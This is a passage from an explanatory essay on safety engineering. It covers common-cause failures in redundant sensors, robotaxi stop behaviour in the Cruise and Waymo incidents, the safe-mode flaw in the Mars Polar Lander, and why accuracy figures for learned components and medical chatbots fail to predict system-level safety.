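| Two-out-of-three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.000055 | 0.01 |

Shared causes make the one-out-of-two system about eight times less dependable than it looked and account for 90 per cent of its remaining failures. They also raise the rate of false shutdowns in the two-out-of-three system from one in 18,000 years to one in a century. Shared failures similarly limited the benefit of voting among separately written programs. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the fraction of failures with shared causes may differ between failures to shut down and false shutdowns. For example,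 a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but cannot close it too early.

The figures also assume that staff notice a false signal from a single sensor, even when the other sensors outvote it. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, an excerpt from another textbook, gives this condition for its formulas and suggests an alarm that sounds when sensors disagree. Without such an alarm, a false signal could go unnoticed until the yearly test. The rate of independent false shutdowns would then rise to about 0.009 a year for two-out-of-two and 0.025 for two-out-of-three, roughly 500 times what the simple formulas give.

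Voting among sensors also doesn't protect against failures elsewhere in the system. If the tank has a single inlet valve that also has a 0.01 chance of failing when needed, replacing one sensor with a one-out-of-two pair lowers the total chance of failure from about 0.02 to about 0.011. Adding a second valve would then reduce it far more than adding a third sensor.

Repairs show the trade-off between availability and safety most directly. In a one-out-of-two system, the yearly test will find one dead sensor about once in 25 years. If a repair takes a month and the staff disconnect both sensors but keep filling the tank, that month adds about 0.0033 to the average chance that the system fails to shut down when needed, 25 times the original 0.00013. If they leave the good sensor working, repairs add only about 0.00004. If they stop using the tank until both sensors work, repairs add nothing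 to the risk, but the plant loses a month's production.

### When more stops make a system less safe

A false shutdown can do harm, although the main international standard for such systems classes it as a safe failure. Lundteigen and Rausand note that it interrupts production, strains equipment and reduces the staff's confidence in the system. Restarting a plant can also be dangerous. Sometimes the false action is itself the hazard, as when an airbag inflates during normal driving.

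The table can be used to estimate when this matters. Suppose the tank needs to be shut down once every ten years, and that every missed shutdown causes an overflow. If 10 per cent of failures are shared, one-out-of-two allows about 0.00011 overflows a year and two-out-of-three about 0.00013. But one-out-of-two also causes about 0.18 more false shutdowns a year, each followed by a restart. If more than about one in 8,000 of these restarts leads to an accident as bad as an overflow, one-out-of-two is the more dangerous system, even though it is less likely to miss a needed shutdown.

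If each false shutdown stops the plant for two days, a one-out-of-two system loses about nine hours a year and a two-out-of-three system about half an hour. Adding a third sensor therefore avoids nearly all the lost time while only slightly increasing the number of missed shutdowns, which helps explain why two-out-of-three is so popular.

All these calculations assume that stopping is safe. For that to be true, the machine must be able to reach the stopped state, that state must be safe where the machine stops, and entering it must not disable another protection. Robotaxis and a Mars lander have shown how designs can fail to meet each condition.

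### The Cruise accident

A car can stop within seconds almost anywhere, but a stopped car in a traffic lane is a danger and a nuisance. The industry therefore speaks of a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that a self-driving car enters to reduce the risk of a crash. The robotaxi company Cruise had a scale of five degraded states for reaching it:

| State | Trouble | What the car did |
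|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needed servicing | Carried on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finished the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and went back for repair |
| 3 | A malfunction that put its driving at risk | Pulled over to a safe place and parked |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slowed gradually on a secondary system, steered out of places such as intersections, and parked |
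| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stopped quickly in its lane and parked |

The more serious the problem, the less choice the car had about where it stopped. After a collision, separate software decided whether the car would pull over out of traffic, as it would in many cases, or stay where it was.

On 2 October 2023, a self-driving Cruise car with nobody on board was crossing an intersection in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman crossing against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at nearly 19 and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

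The engineering firm Exponent investigated for the company, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a California regulator. Exponent traced the second movement to the software's mistake about where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected little of the woman except a raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its response to a side collision was to stop in the outermost lane.

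The car was already in the outermost lane, but it moved anyway because its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so it was not waiting to determine whether it had hit one.

The car stopped dragging the woman because its software entered a degraded state designed for malfunctions. Her body held back the left rear wheel, and after a few seconds the mismatch with the other wheels led the software to stop the car. Without the degraded state, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

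Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. The accident is still a poor example of Leveson's accidents in which nothing fails, because a mislabelled map presumably violated its specification. It fits her control model much better, since the software acted on an incorrect representation of the car's surroundings.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, draws the safety lessons that Cruise had left out of its investigators' scope. Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition is relative and, despite its name, does not guarantee the least possible risk. Any design must also cope with mapping errors, because there will always be some. The car should have known where every nearby pedestrian was, including any underneath it, before it moved.

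Staff at a remote assistance centre connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks the car would have been justified in waiting briefly for their guidance, even if it blocked a lane. He suggests that it may have been designed to move off so quickly because of criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic. This is conjecture, but pressure to keep the road available may have weakened a protection for the people on it.

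NHTSA (2023), the American road safety regulator, recorded a recall of 950 Cruise vehicles and warned that extra movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury. Cruise said in its filing that the fault could arise after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

Two years later, cars from another company, Waymo, caused trouble in the same city by staying still. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that videos showed some of the cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights on. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

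Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation before going ahead. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

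Such a system can clog suddenly. Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes a minute, so they can handle 600 an hour. At 300 an hour they keep up easily. At 1,200 an hour, the backlog grows by 600 every hour, and a car that sends a request at the end of the first hour waits another hour for an answer. The power cut was a common cause, like the shared power supply in the sensor calculation. Each car had a reasonable fallback, but they all depended on the same limited team.

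Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and raises the worry that hundreds of stopped cars could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire. A stop that keeps a robotaxi's passengers safe can endanger people waiting for an ambulance. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

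Waymo then gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", which shifts the balance back towards availability. This is an improvement if the confirmations rarely prevented mistakes, but Waymo's account does not include how often they did.

Cars were stranded again on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow them away. Nobody reported any injuries. A car with a flat battery cannot pull over by itself, however well its software has planned the stop. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor then asked California for standards covering major events and emergencies.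 Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

No single rule would have been right for both the Cruise car, which should have stayed still, and the Waymo cars that should have moved. Waiting for a person's approval before moving is sensible after a collision, when somebody may be under the car, but it is a bad choice in the middle of a dark intersection. A designer who makes a car wait for remote help also has to decide what it should do if no help comes, and the right answer may depend on where the car is. Waymo's crash record is of little use for judging this problem, since a car can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

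### A safe mode that could cancel a rescue

A spacecraft's usual fallback is *safe mode*, in which it drops its planned activities and waits for instructions from Earth. Waiting makes sense only if the spacecraft can receive those instructions. The board that reviewed the loss of the Mars Polar Lander found that safe mode could have left the lander unable to receive commands.

The lander carried two sets of radio receiving equipment. If no command arrived for a set period, a timer was supposed to switch to the backup, on the assumption that the first set had failed. After landing, however, the program ran the timer only if a command had been received since touchdown. If the receiver had broken during the descent, no command could have arrived, so the timer would never have run and the lander would not have switched to the backup.

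Even without this mistake, the timer would have failed because its setting was wrong. The engineers had set it to 24 hours, and it restarted each time the lander woke. The lander was never awake that long at a stretch, so the timer could never reach zero.

The lander had another way to recover from a dead receiver. If it received no new instructions, a stored program would start a few days after landing, switch most of the receiving equipment to the backup at a fixed time, and later put the lander into safe mode. But if another problem sent the lander into safe mode after the program started but before it made the switch, safe mode would have cancelled the program and left the lander waiting for commands through the dead receiver.

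The board did not blame this for the loss. A receiver would have had to fail during the descent, which the board thought improbable, and safe mode would also have had to begin at the wrong time. Each protection was reasonable by itself. Safe mode is meant to cancel stored activities, but nobody had made an exception for the one that could restore contact.

Testing had not revealed the timer's mistakes because, in each relevant test, the engineers sent commands to the simulated lander after it had landed. This satisfied a condition that would have gone unmet if the receiver had been broken. They could have found the conflict with safe mode by leaving the lander without commands for several days and triggering safe mode partway through the stored program. Making the switch to the backup receiver part of safe mode would have removed the conflict.

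## What an accuracy figure says about a learned component

The Cruise car drove off with a woman underneath it because its software had recorded her in the wrong place. Self-driving cars get much of their information about nearby people and vehicles from *learned components*, parts that are trained on data instead of following written rules. Engineers train a component on many images that people have labelled, adjusting it until its answers match the labels, then test it on images they kept back.

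Test results for a learned component are often reported as *accuracy*, the share of test cases in which the component gives the right answer. A pedestrian detector can fail to report somebody who is there (a *missed detection*) or report somebody who isn't (a *false alarm*). *Recall* is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are correct.

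### Two pedestrian detectors

Suppose engineers test two detectors on a million frames from a car's camera, and 1,000 of the frames show a pedestrian in the car's path.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Missed detections | 400 | 10 |
| False alarms | 600 | 4,990 |
| Recall | 60% | 99% |
| Precision | 50% | 17% |

Detector A makes a fifth as many errors as B but misses forty times as many pedestrians. A program that never reported a pedestrian would be exactly as accurate as A, because it would be wrong only in the 1,000 frames that show one.

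Detector B may still cause more harm. At ten frames a second, a million frames is about 28 hours of driving, so B raises about 180 false alarms an hour. If each lasts one frame and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car loses about 2 kilometres per hour each time, which makes the ride jerky. If the alarms come in runs of ten frames, there are only 18 runs an hour, but each slows the car by 22 kilometres per hour within a second. A driver behind who needs a second and a half to react gets 6 metres closer before braking. The manufacturer might then make the car ignore doubtful detections, which would bring back some of the misses.

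A has 390 more misses than B but 4,390 fewer false alarms. B is therefore safer only if the average false alarm does less than about an eleventh as much harm as the average miss. That is probably true on a quiet residential street but may be false on a motorway, where cars follow one another closely and pedestrians are very rare.

### Why accuracy resembles a reliability figure

A reliability figure depends on a specification, a length of time and stated conditions. In an accuracy figure, the labels serve as the specification and the test set serves as the conditions. Both figures are averages, and neither shows which errors are dangerous. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) gives the example of a detector that misses a distant parked car. The usual scores count this as heavily as missing a car that is braking hard just ahead.

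A change in conditions can reverse the accuracy ranking of A and B even if the detectors stay the same. Outside a school, a tenth of the frames might show a pedestrian. If A still misses 40 per cent of pedestrian frames and raises false alarms at the same rate in the others, its accuracy falls to 95.9 per cent, while B's stays at about 99.5 per cent.

An average can also hide the cases in which a component performs worst. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports results for a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The network picked the right one of five position classes for 62 per cent of 11,108 images. It was right for 84 per cent of images in the most common class, but for only 36 and 25 per cent in the two rarest. The pattern of mistakes suggests that the rare classes are the positions furthest to each side,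 which would mean the network did worst when the aircraft was furthest off course.

Unlike a reliability figure, an accuracy figure does not specify a length of time. A detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate and processes ten frames a second makes an error every 100 seconds on average. A brake valve that failed that often would be unacceptable. A car can tolerate such a detector only if most of the errors are brief and the rest of the car can compensate for them.

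### Errors that last

Detector B misses 1 per cent of pedestrian frames, but that figure alone doesn't determine how often a car using it will fail to notice a pedestrian. Suppose the car has ten frames in which to notice one, and a single detection is enough to start the brakes. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible even for a large fleet. If the misses always occur together, perhaps because the person is wearing dark clothes at night and is as hard to see in the tenth frame as in the first, the chance is 1 per cent.

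Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. If a detector that misses one frame has a 0.9 chance of missing the next, its chance of missing all ten is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about one in 260. This model is a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a continuous-time version to model missed detections and establish when a car with such a detector remains stable. They apply the result to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead.

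Errors in real driving data can last much longer than ten frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that missed a car directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames. The detector missed 44 per cent of cars on that dataset, so if its misses had been independent, the chance of 160 in a row would have been about 10⁻⁵⁷. Kaul and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often long misses happen, but it does rule out independence.

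They also found a phantom car that lasted for 19 seconds. An obvious improvement to B is to make the car ignore anything that doesn't appear in three successive frames. If B's false alarms were independent, this rule would let through a false alarm in only about one frame in eight million. But it would not stop a 19-second phantom, and it would delay every real detection by at least a fifth of a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers nearly 3 metres.

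### From a confusion matrix to a car that stops

Engineers can calculate how a component's errors affect the whole car. An early method starts from a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often a component gives each possible answer for each true class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, applied it to a simulated car on a road of 65 cells with a pavement beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement, and must not stop in that cell otherwise. It must never stop in an earlier cell.

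At each step the detector labels the pavement "pedestrian", "object" or "empty". The controller takes the label as true and changes the car's speed by at most one cell per step. In one of the matrices, a real pedestrian gets the right label with probability 10/15, "object" with 2/15 and "empty" with 3/15. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For every position and speed, work out where the car goes next under each of the three labels.
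2. Give each move the probability of the labels that cause it. The result is a Markov chain for the whole car.
3. Use a program called a model checker to compute the probability that the car meets the requirement.

A car that starts at speed 10 has to slow down at every step, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 is 55 cells, exactly the distance available. The labels "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down, so each of the first nine steps succeeds with probability 12/15. The last step requires the label "pedestrian", which has probability 10/15. The car's chance of stopping in the right place is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9 per cent, although the detector is right two thirds of the time. A slower car does much better with the same detector because it has time to recover from mistakes.

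Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. With higher recall the car stopped more reliably for pedestrians, but it also stopped more often when nobody was there. They concluded that maximising either measure could not satisfy all the requirements.

The method multiplies the probabilities for successive steps, which treats errors as independent and may underestimate the car's performance in this example. If the detector gave the same label throughout the approach, the car would stop for the pedestrian with probability 10/15, or about 67 per cent, rather than 9 per cent. Persistent errors can help when the car needs ten right answers in a row, but they are harmful when one right answer in ten is enough. An engineer has to know which case applies before deciding whether a given accuracy is good enough.

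The same three researchers refined the matrix in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023). They made a separate matrix for each range of distances, since detectors do worse on distant objects, and they counted only the information the planner needs. For example, a car that has to stop for a group of pedestrians will stop even if the detector misses one of them. On real driving images, the refined matrices gave less pessimistic estimates of the car's safety than an ordinary confusion matrix.

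But a confusion matrix is an estimate from a limited sample. Detector B missed 10 frames out of 1,000, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true miss rate is about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, warn that an analysis that ignores this uncertainty may pass a dangerous system as safe. They divide the distance to an obstacle into bins, compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin, and widen it to allow for changes within the bin. The model checker then finds the worst case that the intervals permit.

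One test of the method simulated automatic braking from 50 metres at 20 metres per second. With an invented detector whose true behaviour was known, the method's range always contained the observed probability of avoiding a collision. Without the widening, the range contained that probability only for very narrow bins. The chance of a detection in this test depended only on distance, so the test did not include a pedestrian who is hard to see during the whole approach.

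*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a different approach, the *perception contract*. This is a limit on a learned component's error, chosen so that the whole car stays safe as long as the component stays within it. The limit may vary with the true situation. The example is a car that follows another using cameras, in a simulator where rain and fog can make the errors larger. The paper proposes working out which situations the car might really be in and acting as if it were in the riskiest one. Ordinary detectors come with no specification of their errors. A contract would supply one, so an investigator could also check whether a learned component had failed in Leveson's sense.

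### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

Other researchers have tried to build the danger into the score. Philion and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where a car would go next, using more than 1.2 million recorded trajectories. They gave it the true positions of surrounding objects, then the positions that a detector reported, and compared its two predictions. Their score is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities *Q* departs from another set *P*:

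D(P‖Q) = Σ P · ln(P/Q)

Suppose that, given the true objects, the network puts the chance of braking at 90 per cent. The divergence is about 1.76 if missing a pedestrian lowers that chance to 10 per cent, but only about 0.04 if missing a parked car lowers it to 80 per cent. A perfect detector scores zero. When Philion and colleagues showed people scenes on which their score and the standard ones conflicted, people agreed with the new score 79 per cent of the time.

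*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) raises the objection that a change of plan does not precisely reflect how serious an error's consequences are. For example, if a phantom pedestrian raises the chance of braking from 10 to 90 per cent, the divergence is again 1.76, so braking for nobody gets the same score as driving at a pedestrian.

Later scores use physical quantities instead. *LSM* (2024), a safety score for software that detects lane markings, includes a scene in which precision is about 100 per cent but the score is zero, because even with emergency braking, the car would still be moving at about 65 kilometres per hour where it could hit people. In another scene the usual measures are low but the safety score is 0.95. *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane detection in one score and reports that the score finds critical errors that precision and recall miss. But a score's inventors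 decide which errors count as critical, so these results don't show that the score predicts crashes.

Kaul and colleagues keep the two kinds of error apart. For a missed object, they compute the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For a phantom, they compute the needless braking and add it up for as long as the phantom lasts. If a car closes on an object at speed *v* from distance *R* and takes time *t* to react, the braking it needs is

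a = v² / 2(R − vt)

A car travelling at 8 metres per second towards a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, needs to brake at only about 1.4 metres per second squared. This is gentle, but the 19-second phantom slowed the car by a total of 7.2 metres per second. The table shows the results for cars in one set of driving data. Kaul and colleagues called a miss critical if it needed braking of at least 4 metres per second squared.

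| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Needless braking, total (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT but caused less needless braking, because its phantoms were less persistent. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms and the most critical misses, so choosing between it and AB3DMOT resembles choosing between A and B. On a second dataset, AB3DMOT caused less needless braking than CenterPoint, so these scores, too, depend on the test conditions.

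Across all the tests, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds, but the rest were not all dangerous. The filter that picks out possible collisions has no information about lanes, and about 90 per cent of the critical missed cars in the first data set were outside the test vehicle's path. The worst phantom scored 200 metres per second (720 kilometres per hour), more speed than any car could lose. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases worth examining, but say the scores do not replace tests in which the car reacts to its own mistakes.

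### Hazards without a fault

In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, a car industry standard for dangers of this kind. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262 applies if a camera cable breaks and the car misses a pedestrian, while ISO 21448 applies if low sun dazzles a working camera or the detector doesn't recognise a person carrying a ladder.

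The standard attributes such hazards to *functional insufficiencies*. Some are gaps in the specification, where the designers left out something the car needed to do. Leveson would call this a flawed requirement. Others are performance limits, such as a detector's miss rate. An insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour only under a *triggering condition*, such as the low sun.

Engineers who follow the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, so manufacturers must choose and justify their own criteria. A test set can help measure performance in known scenarios, but it is much less useful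 for finding unknown ones, because somebody had to collect and label every image in it.

### The case against judging by accuracy

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to all AI systems. The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common alternative to accuracy. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a frame with a pedestrian, than to a randomly chosen negative one. Detectors A and B could be the same model with its alarm threshold set high or low. They would then have the same AUC, above 0.98, although one misses forty times as many pedestrians as the other.

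Kroll and colleagues treat a good benchmark result as a property of a component, so Leveson's argument about reliable parts applies to it. Engineers also judge a component under conditions they have assumed, such as simulated fog, so the result depends on whether they foresaw how people will use the system. Kroll and colleagues conclude that good results are necessary but "do not on their own establish safety". They think this holds even for a large general-purpose model that seems to be a single component, because it absorbs many inputs and human decisions that engineers would otherwise examine separately.

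American health organisations used a model to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted the cost of each patient's treatment, which served as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Testing the predictions against cost data could not have revealed this, however accurate they were, because the fault was in the choice to predict cost.

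Most of the paper's other evidence comes from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. These disasters show that organisations can overlook known dangers, but not how often an accurate model makes a system unsafe.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, criticized developers for treating test-set accuracy as a target when it is only a proxy for some of the risks. They interviewed 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees thought the safety engineering methods STPA and FMEA could give their work a useful structure, but fitting either method into a fast-moving industry looked difficult.

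For a car with a pedestrian detector, an analyst using STPA would start from the command to brake and ask when it could be dangerous:

- The car does not brake for a pedestrian.
- The car brakes for nobody while another car is close behind.
- The car brakes too late, because the detector missed the first few frames.
- The car releases the brakes too soon, because the detector loses the pedestrian halfway through the stop.

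An accuracy figure counts the errors behind all four together with harmless ones. A single missed frame might cause the fourth if the car's software releases the brakes at once, but have no effect if the software waits half a second.

The analyst then looks for causes, which for a learned component may lie in its training. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and found that only two modelled development as well as operation. They therefore added control loops for collecting data and training the model, and others for the layers inside the neural network. They tried this on an automatic emergency braking system.

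Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on a warning system for blood infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and text-to-image programs. The steps still worked, but the analysts had to adapt them because some models are hard to inspect, act with little supervision or produce complicated outputs. Studies like these produce lists of hazards and safety requirements, but nobody has yet shown that systems analysed this way have fewer accidents.

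### Two replies

Defenders of accuracy can reply that good design cannot make up for a car's inability to perceive its surroundings. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) supports this with a model of a self-driving car in which a perception failure probability of one in 1,000 leads to visibly more accidents than one in 10,000. Kroll and colleagues also accept that component performance is necessary.

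How much accuracy is enough depends on the system. A fenced railway needs no pedestrian detector, and a delivery robot that moves at walking pace can manage with a poor one. If a car's detector completely misses one pedestrian in 100, that is probably far too many when the car has no other protection, but it may be acceptable when the car has a second sensor that fails independently of the first.

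The other reply is to count only dangerous errors as failures, so that the detector's reliability would measure its safety, much as in the dependability taxonomy. Engineers can define failure this way, and the weighted scores are attempts to do so. But whether a particular miss is dangerous depends on the car's speed, its brakes, the other traffic and how long the miss lasts. Engineers can't get that information by testing the detector on labelled images. They have to test it in a car, or in a good simulation of one, to count the dangerous errors.

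## Experiments with accurate models inside larger systems

Researchers can test a model alone and then with people or other models to measure how well its score alone predicts the performance of the larger system. If the combination does worse than its best part, one of the parts may have performed worse than it did alone. If none did, the loss came from their interaction. This resembles Leveson's distinction between component-failure and component-interaction accidents, except that the standard for each part is its measured score alone instead of a specification.

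### Medical advice from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including pneumonia and a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

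The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant judged up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 per cent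 of the control group did.

The conversations show that the loss happened in two stages:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the first loss came from participants leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only some of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Participants gave an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of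 which 38.7 per cent were right, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Mostly, though, the models were working from different information than in the test, and a score of 95 per cent on complete descriptions does not measure how well a model performs on incomplete ones.

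The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions improved the odds, and participants named few. This can't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, because the researchers scored both groups the same way.

Two tests without real users failed to predict the result. The models usually passed a set of 236 medical examination questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario that fewer than 20 per cent of its users got right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, much more often than real people did, and found different scenarios easy. They still fell far short of the 95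 per cent that the models achieved alone, which suggests that some information gets lost whenever one party has the symptoms and the other has the medical knowledge.

### When a person and a model do better than either

Systems that came before chatbots also showed this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the paper converted 370 results to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

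The combinations of people and models did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of results for the better of the two.

The clearest losses from combining people and AI came on tasks where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). Combinations did better on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be chance. Combining people and AI helped when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

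Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference. Both had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The observed score of 69 per cent could arise without either the person or the AI performing worse than before. If they make their mistakes independently, they disagree about 48 per cent of the reviews, and because a review is either fake or genuine, one of them must be right each time. Somebody who always sided with the right one would score 88 per cent, and somebody who always sided with the AI would score 73 per cent. If people side with the AI in a fraction *q* of the disagreements, with no idea who is right, they score 55 + 18*q* per cent, which equals 69 per cent when *q* is about 0.78.

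So people who sided with the AI in roughly four out of five disagreements would produce this result, even if neither they nor the AI had become less accurate. In the bird task, the same assumption gives a maximum accuracy of about 95 per cent. People reached 90 per cent, so they must usually have known when to trust themselves.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts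 of a task, but this is a correlation across very different experiments, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In most of them, participants were not told whether their answers had been right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants were told, though the evidence is tentative. This fits the calculation, since people who never find out who was right can't learn whom to trust.

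### Clinicians with newer models

Neither professional training nor better models remove the gap between a model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians diagnosed difficult kidney cases and could give three possible answers. They included the right one 37.2 per cent of the time unaided and 57.5 per cent of the time with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 per cent.

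The same paper compares two earlier trials. In one, by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 75 per cent with ordinary resources and 82 and 85 per cent in two versions of a planned collaboration with a model. The model alone scored 90 per cent. In the other, by Goh and colleagues, access to a model made no clear difference to doctors' performance, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than either group of doctors.

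Other trials show that a model helped people, but not how much of the model's ability went unused. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5 per cent of the students' top diagnoses were right with a model and 32.4 per cent without one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a smaller gain, from 65 to 75 per cent.

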